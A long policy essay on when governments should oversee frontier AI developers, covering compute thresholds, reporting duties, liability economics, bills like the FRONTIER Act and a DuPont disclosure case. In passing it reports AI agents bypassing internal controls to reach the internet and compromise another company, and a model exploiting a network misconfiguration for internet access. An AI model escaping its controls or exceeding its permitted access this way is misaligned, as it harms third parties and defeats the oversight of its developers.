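# When governments should oversee frontier AI developers, and the legal duties short of a ban

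## What is a trigger for oversight, and what lies between a ban and no rules?

Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first American rule aimed at these companies dates from October 2023. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, counts three American states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union as having statutes on such models. Congress has bills but no statute. People in the field disagree about what should bring a developer under government oversight and how much the law should then require.

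### Frontier models and the harm lawmakers have in mind

A general-purpose model learns from a very large body of text, images or code, and people can use it for many tasks, from drafting letters to finding flaws in software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains a frontier model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

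Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier AI in 2023, distinguished two meanings of "frontier". It can refer to models at or beyond the current cutting edge, so that the category moves with the field and last year's leading model eventually drops out. It can also refer to any model above a certain level of risk, a category that keeps growing and in time includes models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable, because the main problem for governments was not knowing what the newest models could do.

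American lawmakers have mostly settled instead for a fixed threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The threshold is usually 10^26, which would take a supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second about three years. The measure is practical because developers can count operations, and more operations have tended to produce more capable models. But a fixed threshold fits the second of the two meanings, since a model that has crossed it stays above it no matter how ordinary it becomes.

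Lawmakers worry about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could materially contribute to mass harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or hacking without human direction. Compute is only a proxy for these capabilities. Developers typically learn what a model can do by testing it, and some tests can't be done until training is over.

A model can affect outsiders before it is released. Developers use their own unreleased models, for instance to write code or run experiments, and this is called "internal use". In July 2026, OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

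How bad must the possible harm be? American statutes and bills answer with the term "catastrophic risk", and a good specimen of the definition is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has sponsors from both parties and has not become law. It sets the bar at a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Size alone is not enough. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

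- giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It would probably also exclude a model that helped thousands of swindlers commit small, unconnected frauds, because no single incident would be large enough. It also excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Maldonado points out that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data fall under other laws, which regulate how people use a system rather than how developers build it.

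### Who owes duties, and when may the state step in?

The question of when the government should oversee an AI developer contains two questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

A coverage trigger is the criterion that determines who owes standing duties, the routine obligations that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as publishing test results. An action trigger is a finding that entitles the state to step in against a particular model or developer, for example by ordering a company to switch something off.

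A law can impose duties on many developers but let the government halt a model only in narrow circumstances. Suppose a small company finishes training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has had no accident and has hidden nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act it would still be a frontier developer, because it has crossed the compute line. It would have to publish a report on the model at or before release, and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it had reason to believe that someone had stolen the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. But the Secretary of Commerce could not halt the model under the bill on these facts, because that requires a determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the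 bill's two lead sponsors, describes this as the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

How narrow this is in practice would depend on how officials and courts interpret the word "present". On one reading, any risk that exists today is a present risk, however small the chance that it causes harm this year.

Some policies have only a coverage test or only an action trigger. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has a coverage test based on a model's hacking ability but no action trigger, because developers take part voluntarily. Ordinary consumer law has only an action trigger. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue any company that deceives its customers about safety, but no AI developer has to register or report anything beforehand.

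The two triggers need different kinds of test, because mistakes cost different amounts. A developer has to know whether it is covered before anyone knows whether its model is dangerous, so the coverage test must be something it can check for itself, even if the result is crude. If the test sweeps in a harmless model, the price is some paperwork. A mistaken order to shut a model down can cost a company its main product, and a mistaken decision to leave it running can cost far more than that. It is reasonable to want better evidence there. (Fines for breaking a standing duty go with coverage. A developer can owe one for a late report on a perfectly safe model.)

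The triggers also depend on each other. Officials cannot find that a model is dangerous if they know nothing about it, and most of what they could know comes from the developer. Under one proposed action trigger, the state would act only when a developer conceals a dangerous capability. The proposal doesn't specify who must tell the authorities what, and it is hard to see how it could work without this, since officials can hardly fault a developer for withholding information it had no duty to disclose.

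### The measures in between

Between no special rules and a ban there are many possible demands. In rough order of weight, they run as follows.

1. Existing law only. AI developers face the same rules as other businesses: Merken and Scarcella list, among others, the duty of public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and state laws on notifying people whose data has leaked. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it.

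2. Publication. The developer posts its safety framework, the written rules by which it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and usually a report on each new model. Anyone can read them, including rivals, so developers may black out sensitive parts.

3. Confidential reporting. The developer tells an authority things it would not tell the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, larger developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models.

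4. Incident reporting. An event sets this duty off, whatever the date of the next scheduled report. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model are the standard examples of a critical safety incident.

5. Audit. An outsider looks inside the company and checks its practices. The easier job is to establish whether the developer followed its own framework; the harder one, which some bills would give to a licensed independent verifier, is to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

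6. Licensing. Training or releasing a model is unlawful until an authority approves it. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close, since, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it, the most powerful developers would have to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market.

7. Emergency orders. The government suspends or restricts a particular model for a limited time. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90.

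8. A ban. The law forbids training or releasing models beyond some line, either indefinitely or for a set period (a moratorium). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026 on the ground that America would lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The ranking of these duties by burden is debatable in places, especially for licensing and emergency orders. A licensing rule delays every covered model, including the harmless ones. An emergency order affects one model, perhaps for a few weeks, but the developer may lose all use of it meanwhile. Which is heavier depends on whether one objects more to routine delay or to sudden use of state power.

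A single bill can combine several of these measures. The FRONTIER Act includes publication, reporting, audits and emergency orders, but no licence for models. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence but is a registry, because the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contact people, and the provision contains no safety test for the model.

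Stricter measures generally require more work from the government as well as the developer. Publication duties need few officials, but a licensing office must employ people who can quickly tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Toner and Fist concluded in 2023 that a registry and reporting duties were ready to put into law, while licences to train models would be difficult to implement at the time. Agencies lacked expertise, good practice in managing the risks had not matured, and a heavy burden might drive developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. That judgement is now three years old, and they did not rule out stricter rules later. Legislatures have so far also tended to pass lighter rules first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while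 more modest ones, close to what developers already did, became law.

### From voluntary promises to statutes, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks.

- October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order under which developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests, at a time when, as Maldonado notes, no model on the market had crossed that line.

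- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and scale and took no account of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

- January 2025: President Trump revoked the Biden order on the first day of the new term, as Mondaq recounts.

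- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law built on publication and incident reporting.

- March 2026: New York amended its RAISE Act, signed the previous December, to bring its definition of a frontier model into line with California's.

- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates from that moment a marked shift in how Trump administration officials spoke about the risks.

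- 2 June 2026: Trump signed the executive order under which developers may give the government early access to their most capable models.

- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had by now released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with a three-year preemption (displacement) of state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

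- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, the third of the state laws.

- 23 July 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), grew out of the June draft.

- The same week: two other House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, as set out in Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

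- 17 September 2026: eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, by the count of Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

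## Why choose something lighter than a ban and stronger than ordinary liability?

People harmed by an AI developer can already sue it. Under strict liability, which courts keep mainly for very dangerous activities such as using explosives, whoever causes the harm pays for it. Under the more common negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Both rules give companies a reason to be careful without officials telling them how. Anyone who favors special duties for frontier developers, but not a ban, therefore has to explain why lawsuits fall short and why a ban isn't needed.

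### When lawsuits fall short

The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a journal in 1984). Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, argued that the choice between lawsuits and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

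Lawsuits usually make better use than regulation of what companies know about their own risks. A regulator who can't see how risky each company is must set one standard for all of them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that the safer companies then spend too much on precaution and the more dangerous ones too little, whereas a company that expects to pay for its own accidents can adjust its precautions to what it knows. AI developers know more than officials about their own models, but less about some of the things a model might help with, such as nuclear weapons, where governments keep the important facts secret. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants national laboratories to test the most powerful models for this kind of help, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider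 requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. In Shavell's model, the case for rules is stronger if the regulator knows something that companies don't and the companies underestimate the danger.

Ordinary liability depends on victims suing, and Shavell noted that they often don't when harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear, or is spread so thinly that no single person finds a case worthwhile. AI harms could be very hard to trace. If an attacker used two companies' chatbots and a third model downloaded for free, it could be difficult to tell which one made the difference. Lorica (2026) adds in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that a fault in the underlying model may look much like a mistake by the business that built a product on it. The public knows who broke into Hugging Face in July because OpenAI disclosed it. Merken and Scarcella report that the link between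 OpenAI's agents and several later incidents is still an allegation.

Running costs favour lawsuits, at least at first sight. Courts cost money only when something has gone wrong, while inspectors need salaries in quiet years too. But lawsuits are an expensive way to move money: Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. And there are only a few frontier developers, so watching them should cost far less than inspecting every restaurant. (This is also a reason to keep the coverage trigger narrow.)

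### What a company cannot pay

Ability to pay matters most for AI. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected loss (the chance multiplied by the harm) is $500 million a year. But if the developer is worth only $50 billion, no court can take more than that from it, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year.

Now suppose that better security would cost $100 million a year and halve the risk. This would be worthwhile for society because it would prevent $250 million a year in expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million a year, so a developer that considered only money would refuse. The prospect of losing the whole business doesn't change this, because the $50 million in expected liability already includes that loss.

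Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". In Shavell's model, a company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance that someone sues afterwards, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) · h. The two sums match only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. If the chance of a suit were only 50%, the developer's expected liability would fall again, from $50 million to $25 million. Courts can sometimes correct for unlikely suits by doubling or tripling the damages, but this has no effect on a company that couldn't pay the original sum.

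A rule can work better than lawsuits even when companies have enough money to cover the average accident. Shavell worked through an example with companies that could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Lawsuits did better than a uniform rule when each company had $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and still did better at $70,000 and 65%. The rule did better at $60,000 and 50%, although $60,000 would have covered the average accident. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model assumes that the regulator knows the odds of an accident, which nobody does for frontier AI. The exact point where the rule becomes better therefore matters less than the general result that lawsuits lose their advantage as companies have less money and are less likely to be sued.

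A developer's inability to pay damages justifies special rules only for harms well above the level at which American bills start counting a risk as catastrophic. That level is $1 billion of property damage, which a developer worth $50 billion could pay. It could probably pay for 50 deaths as well. For harms closer to the minimum, the case for special rules has to rely on the difficulty of tracing harm and on gaps in what developers know. The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion, although a disaster might wipe out much of that value before any court ruled.

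Requiring insurance is one way to make companies face the full cost of their risks without telling them what to do. If the law required the developer in the example to insure itself for $500 billion, a fair premium would be about $500 million a year. The insurer would cut that to $250 million once the better security was in place, so spending the $100 million on security would save the developer money. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that insurers can regulate conduct better than governments because they have better information and compete for customers. But the developer won't buy this cover unless the law forces it to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, points out that a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against losses that would never fall on it. Lorica doubts that insurers could price the risk at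 all with so little history. It would also be hard to find an insurer able to cover a $500 billion loss.

Shavell's general answer was to use rules and lawsuits together. In the example where companies had $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best legal minimum was $70 of precaution each, compared with about $86 if the rule were used alone. The minimum could be lower because the threat of a suit pushed most companies above it. This is a decent economic argument for light rules, as long as obeying them doesn't protect a company from being sued. But when companies could pay for too little of the harm, or were too unlikely to be sued, lawsuits added nothing and the rule had to be as strict as it would be alone. Both situations probably apply to frontier AI, so a light minimum backed by lawsuits might be fine for a billion-dollar accident but nearly useless for a $500 billion one.

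### Rules for a danger that officials don't understand well

Officials can write a strict rule only if they know what to require. To prevent boiler explosions, they can specify the thickness of the steel. Nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for a frontier model, and one that was right in January might be out of date by June.

Management-based regulation is one way around this. It requires a company to make its own plan for controlling risks. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who named the approach in a 2003 article, contrasted it with two older kinds of rule, those that prescribe a technology and those that set a result and leave the method to the company. Food safety is the classic example of management-based regulation. A processing plant must work out where contamination could enter, decide how to control it at each point, and keep records. Inspectors then check that the plant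 has an adequate plan and follows it.

Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited industries where companies differ a lot and the government can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way one can measure smoke from a chimney. It meets the first less well, because there are only a few developers and they do broadly similar things. A common standard may therefore become possible sooner than it did in food processing.

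The safety frameworks in California's law and the FRONTIER Act are management-based rules. Their weakness is that a company can write itself an easy plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups raised this objection in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, arguing that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, also doesn't think developers should write their own rules, but accepts that regulators will need developers' technical help.

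I think the objection is right about plans that nobody judges, and weaker against plans that an outsider can reject.

 

An official or independent verifier who sees several developers' plans can hold the weakest to the standard of the best, rather than invent one from scratch.

The state also has to decide what to do when a company breaks its own plan. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the company. If that fails, it warns the company, then fines it, then prosecutes, and at the top it suspends or revokes the company's licence. The severe penalties make the mild ones work, because a company that knows they could follow has reason to cooperate early. A regulator with only a severe penalty is in a weak position, because companies know it will hesitate to close one of them over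 a minor breach such as late paperwork.

California's pyramid has no top of this kind. Its law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If it required the $100 million security measure from the example, a developer could skip the measure, pay one maximum fine and save $99 million. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would supply a top. But moving up the pyramid takes time and is safe only if the company's early failures are survivable. If a model's first serious failure might do irreversible harm, the regulator may need to start near the top.

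### What each duty is for

The various duties answer different problems. Publication, confidential reporting and incident reporting answer ignorance. Audits answer false claims, because a developer gains from looking safer than it is. (A law that punished only concealment would also address false claims, though it might teach developers not to test.)

Neither kind of duty does much to prevent underspending on safety. A developer could publish an honest plan, pass an audit showing that it followed the plan, and still spend a tenth of what it should. Binding standards, compulsory insurance and large penalties give developers a financial reason to spend more. Irreversible harm must be prevented, with an emergency order if there is likely to be a warning and with licensing or a ban if there isn't, though licensing causes delays and mistakes of its own.

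American arguments for regulation rely heavily on underspending and irreversible harm, while California's law mostly addresses a lack of information. Starting there may still be sensible, since officials who know very little would set bad standards.

### The case for a ban

People who favour a ban think the intermediate duties only work if society survives an accident and can still impose fines, hear lawsuits and improve the rules. If the worst case is human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to machines, those remedies would no longer be available, and insurance could not cover the loss.

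No developer can show that its methods would control a system much more capable than the people who built it. Controls on present systems already fail. Lorica recounts that in September, after the July break-in, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. Testing may not be enough either, because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with aviation, where engineers have long records of accidents and know how aircraft fail. They therefore propose stopping training runs above a compute limit instead of judging each finished model.

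The most distinctive argument is about timing. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that wait will still be able to stop development later. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and a developer cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slow end, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. At some point a limit on large training runs would no longer catch the dangerous ones, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

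This argument strongly supports acting before the danger is obvious, but it less clearly supports a ban now. Barnett recommends measures short of a ban. Governments should track chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors inside companies. Several of these are the same intermediate duties, justified differently. The disagreement is about whether a warning will arrive in time to use the powers that those duties support. Someone who expects a dangerous model to look ordinary until it is too late has good reason to find reporting inadequate.

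A ban also has to be workable. Lorica asks what a ban on AI that improves itself would prohibit, and whether it would cover a coding assistant that speeds up a training pipeline. A compute limit is clearer, but the version Barnett describes would need monitored data centres, restrictions on some research, and inspections that rival states could trust. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today. A country that stopped alone would put itself at a disadvantage and might only change which country built the dangerous system.

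### The case for no special rules

The opposing argument starts with existing law. President Trump said on 14 September 2026 that current powers were already adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). This argument has some merit. Besides the consumer and securities rules, the Justice Department could use fraud and computer-crime statutes against a developer that recklessly let an autonomous system break the law, according to Merken and Scarcella. Legislators could also strengthen liability law without creating a regulator. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care (Reason, 2025).

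The risk is also uncertain. Frontier AI has not caused frequent disasters so far, and a regulator that misjudges the risk could burden developers heavily without improving safety. If Chinese developers faced no similar rules, delays in America could let them take the lead and decide how safe the leading models are.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that oversees it, is perhaps the sceptic's best point. Officials will depend on the leading developers for expertise, and those developers may welcome rules that are too expensive for new rivals to follow. Private checkers can go wrong in a similar way. Lorica cites the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that issued them.

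These arguments are stronger against some duties than others. Foreign competition is a serious objection to a long halt, but a much weaker one to a report that takes a few employees a few weeks to write. The risk of regulatory capture favors simple duties that leave officials little discretion, but it doesn't show that having no duties would be safer. Existing law mostly applies only after harm occurs, so it is weakest where the possible harm is largest. Still, if the annual chance of catastrophe in the earlier example were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year, and few new rules would be worth having.

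### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would fall between these positions. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. These details come from Rozen's accounts of the talks, and Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no text had been published.

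Under the Senate plan, an official could ask whether a company is taking reasonable care, the central question of negligence law, before anyone is harmed. In an ordinary lawsuit, a court asks this only after someone has suffered harm. The AI LEAD Act would keep that order, and so, broadly, would the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes as a move towards product liability. The Senate plan would not require anyone to trace an injury or find a defendant rich enough to pay for it.

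Rozen could not establish what would count as reasonable care. Courts often look to what careful companies in the same business do, which is a poor guide if the whole industry underspends. If every developer in the invented example refuses the $100 million security measure, refusing it looks normal. Without government tests or standards, a duty of care would therefore only endorse what companies already do. Still, a vague standard has the advantage that it can tighten as knowledge improves, without a new act of Congress.

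The talks did not get that far. Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill by the end of September and that no committee action was possible before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The plan would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The main proposals had changed by 4 December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

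## Should the state act only when a developer hides a dangerous capability?

As of December 2026, the main bills in Congress would each let a regulator block a dangerous model. A narrower proposal would let the state step in only when a developer knows of a dangerous capability and has not told the authorities about it. This rule would apply whether the model is on sale or still inside the company.

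### The case for waiting until someone hides something

People can recognise concealment as wrong without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. If a company learns that its model can break into the control systems of a power grid and keeps quiet, the grid's operators lose the chance to protect themselves. To prove concealment, officials have to establish what the company knew and whom it told, questions that courts routinely answer in fraud cases. The duty of care that senators discussed in September would require someone to decide how much safety is enough, which is much harder.

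The state may also need information more than it needs control of the company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells a government office, which passes the report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and repair weak points in infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with very little effect. Policymakers impose new security requirements on developers, but nobody halts the model.

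If the state acted only when a developer hid a dangerous capability, honest developers would have little to fear. They could report what they found and carry on, and the agency receiving the reports would make few decisions for the industry to influence. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Although they had disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, they agreed that nobody knew where AI was heading. Some forecasters expected a technology about as important as the word processor, and others expected machines more capable than people. A public that doesn't know what companies are building could pass foolish laws or fail to pass necessary ones. Ball and Kokotajlo therefore wanted developers to disclose more, without needing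 a regulator to approve their safety arguments. They didn't propose that the state act only on concealment, but their reasoning is probably the best support for starting with that rule.

### Withholding from whom?

"Withholding" can mean that a developer keeps a capability from the public, keeps it from the authorities, or avoids finding out about it.

Keeping a capability from the public for a while is often sensible, because publicity would also alert attackers. O'Brien and colleagues modelled their proposal on the way security researchers handle software flaws, where the finder warns those who can fix the problem before telling everyone else. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to hear as soon as a developer first observed a major new capability. They worried that otherwise only AI companies and a few senior officials would know about systems that could change the world. To address the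 security problem, they proposed announcing only that a developer had reached the capability, and not how. That helps, although rivals would still learn that the capability is possible. A sensible rule against concealment would not punish a developer that has told the government and is waiting for agencies to repair the weak points.

The trigger is hiding a dangerous capability from the authorities. The law would have to specify which office a developer must tell and by when. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers had no clear place in the American government to send a voluntary report.

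If the state acted only when a developer hid a dangerous capability, it would miss developers that avoid finding out. A developer that never tests whether its model can help with a biological weapon has nothing to hide. But the public is no safer than if the developer had hidden the result, and may be less safe, since nobody knows that the model needs guarding. Developers can also run a weak test, or stop a test once the results begin to look bad. Criminal law sometimes treats people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it, and a reporting law could do the same. It would cover a developer that suspected a danger, but not one that didn't think to test for it.

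### A duty to report, and a chance of getting caught

If the state is to act only when a developer hides a dangerous capability, the law must first require developers to disclose such capabilities. American law has no general duty to disclose AI capabilities, and the ban on deceiving customers doesn't oblige a developer to inform the government.

The executive branch has started to ask for more disclosure. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). But incidents are a narrower category than capabilities, so a model that has shown in a test that it could help with a weapon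 may not have caused any incident to disclose.

Once the duty exists, the developer has to expect that breaking it will cost more than obeying. Suppose that silence about a capability is worth $40 million to a developer, perhaps because it can release a product on schedule. The silence lasts 90 days, and the fine is $1 million a day. If officials find out, the developer pays $90 million. If *p* is the chance that they find out, a developer that thinks only about money will report when

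p × $90 million > $40 million

which means that *p* must be above 40/90, or about 44%. A fine of $2 million a day would halve this to about 22%. A single fine of $1 million for the whole episode would never be enough, even if detection were certain. Nor would $1 million a day be enough if the silence were worth more than $90 million.

A 44% chance of detection would be hard to achieve. A leaking chemical plant leaves traces in water and blood that an outsider can measure, whereas an unreleased model's capability may show up only in test results on the company's own servers. Officials could compare developers with each other. If three report that their newest models can do something dangerous, and a fourth with a similar model reports nothing, officials have reason to question the fourth. But this works least well for the leading developer, which is the most likely to discover something new.

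Officials can also demand documents and question people under oath, but they need some reason to start. To get one, they would probably need regular reports, inspections, or employees who can speak without losing their jobs. Honest developers would be subject to these measures too, because officials have to check them to find the dishonest ones. The promise to leave honest developers alone is therefore weaker than it appears.

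It is also hard to decide when a company "knows" something. One engineer may see a worrying result on Monday, a colleague may doubt it on Tuesday, and managers may not hear of it for a month. The total owed in daily fines depends on which of these dates counts.

### What DuPont knew

American chemical companies have had a similar duty for decades. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The duty applies even if no one has yet been harmed.

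DuPont had used a chemical called PFOA in connection with Teflon products at a West Virginia plant since 1951. According to EPA's memorandum on its case against the company (EPA 2013), DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. It did not send EPA the results. By 1987 it also understood that the drinking water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own community guideline allowed. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991 but did not report it either. In 1997, under a waste permit, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied within about a month but left out the 1981 data.

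The missing results came to light through a lawsuit rather than an inspection. Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over the contaminated water, obtained DuPont's documents and sent copies to EPA in March 2001. By then, DuPont had held the placenta data for almost twenty years.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and to spend another $6.25 million on research and school projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest civil administrative one it had ever obtained under any environmental law. Seven of the eight counts were for failing to report substantial risks. DuPont said it had settled "without any admission of liability," according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

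The penalty could in theory have been far larger. Daily fines for the placenta data alone came to $183.8 million. But EPA thought it might lose in court, and the EPA memorandum explains how:

- DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted similar data from animals, so the human data merely confirmed them. If a judge had agreed that the silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the maximum would have fallen to about $6.1 million.
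- A five-year time limit might have applied. If it had cut off the older days of silence, the maximum would have been about $16.6 million. On a harsher reading EPA could not have brought the charge at all.
- For the tap water, EPA had muddied its own rules. From 1991 it ran a programme that let companies settle old reporting failures, and the judge had great difficulty working out what DuPont still had to report.

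An AI developer could use the first of these defences by arguing that an alarming test result added little to what officials already knew from its earlier models.

The $10.25 million penalty, which covered all eight counts, was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the placenta data alone. If officials collected the same share in the invented example, the $90 million fine would fall to about $5 million, and the developer would profit from silence even if it were certain to be caught. EPA calculated that the penalty was much larger than DuPont's economic gain from the main violations. But a fine larger than the gain deters only if detection is likely, and detection in this case took two decades and a lawsuit.

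The reporting duty gave EPA a basis for punishing DuPont once the documents came out. After EPA filed its first complaint in 2004, companies sent it significantly more reports, including useful information about risks too small to require one. Enforcement therefore seems to have changed companies' behaviour, but late. Speed matters more in AI, because a capability that a developer hides for six months may have spread to several other models before anyone else learns of it.

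### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company that has to reveal bad news may prefer not to learn it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a company doesn't know how harmful its product is but can pay for a test, and customers buy less if they think the product is dangerous.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns $100 million if customers know it is safe and $20 million if they know it is dangerous. If the law requires the company to publish any test result, customers who hear nothing assume that it hasn't tested, and it earns $50 million. If it does test, it earns $60 million on average, so the test is worth $10 million to the company.

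If the company can keep a bad result to itself, customers become more suspicious of silence, so a silent company earns only $40 million. A company that tests earns $100 million if the result is good, and can stay silent and earn $40 million if it is bad. It earns $70 million on average, compared with $40 million without a test, so the test is now worth $30 million. If the test costs $20 million, the company will run it only when it can hide a bad result.

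In general, where π(h) is the company's profit when customers expect harm *h*, and *s* is the harm they expect from a silent company under voluntary disclosure, the value of a test is

- compulsory disclosure: E[π(h)] − π(E[h])
- voluntary disclosure: E[max{π(h), π(s)}] − π(s)

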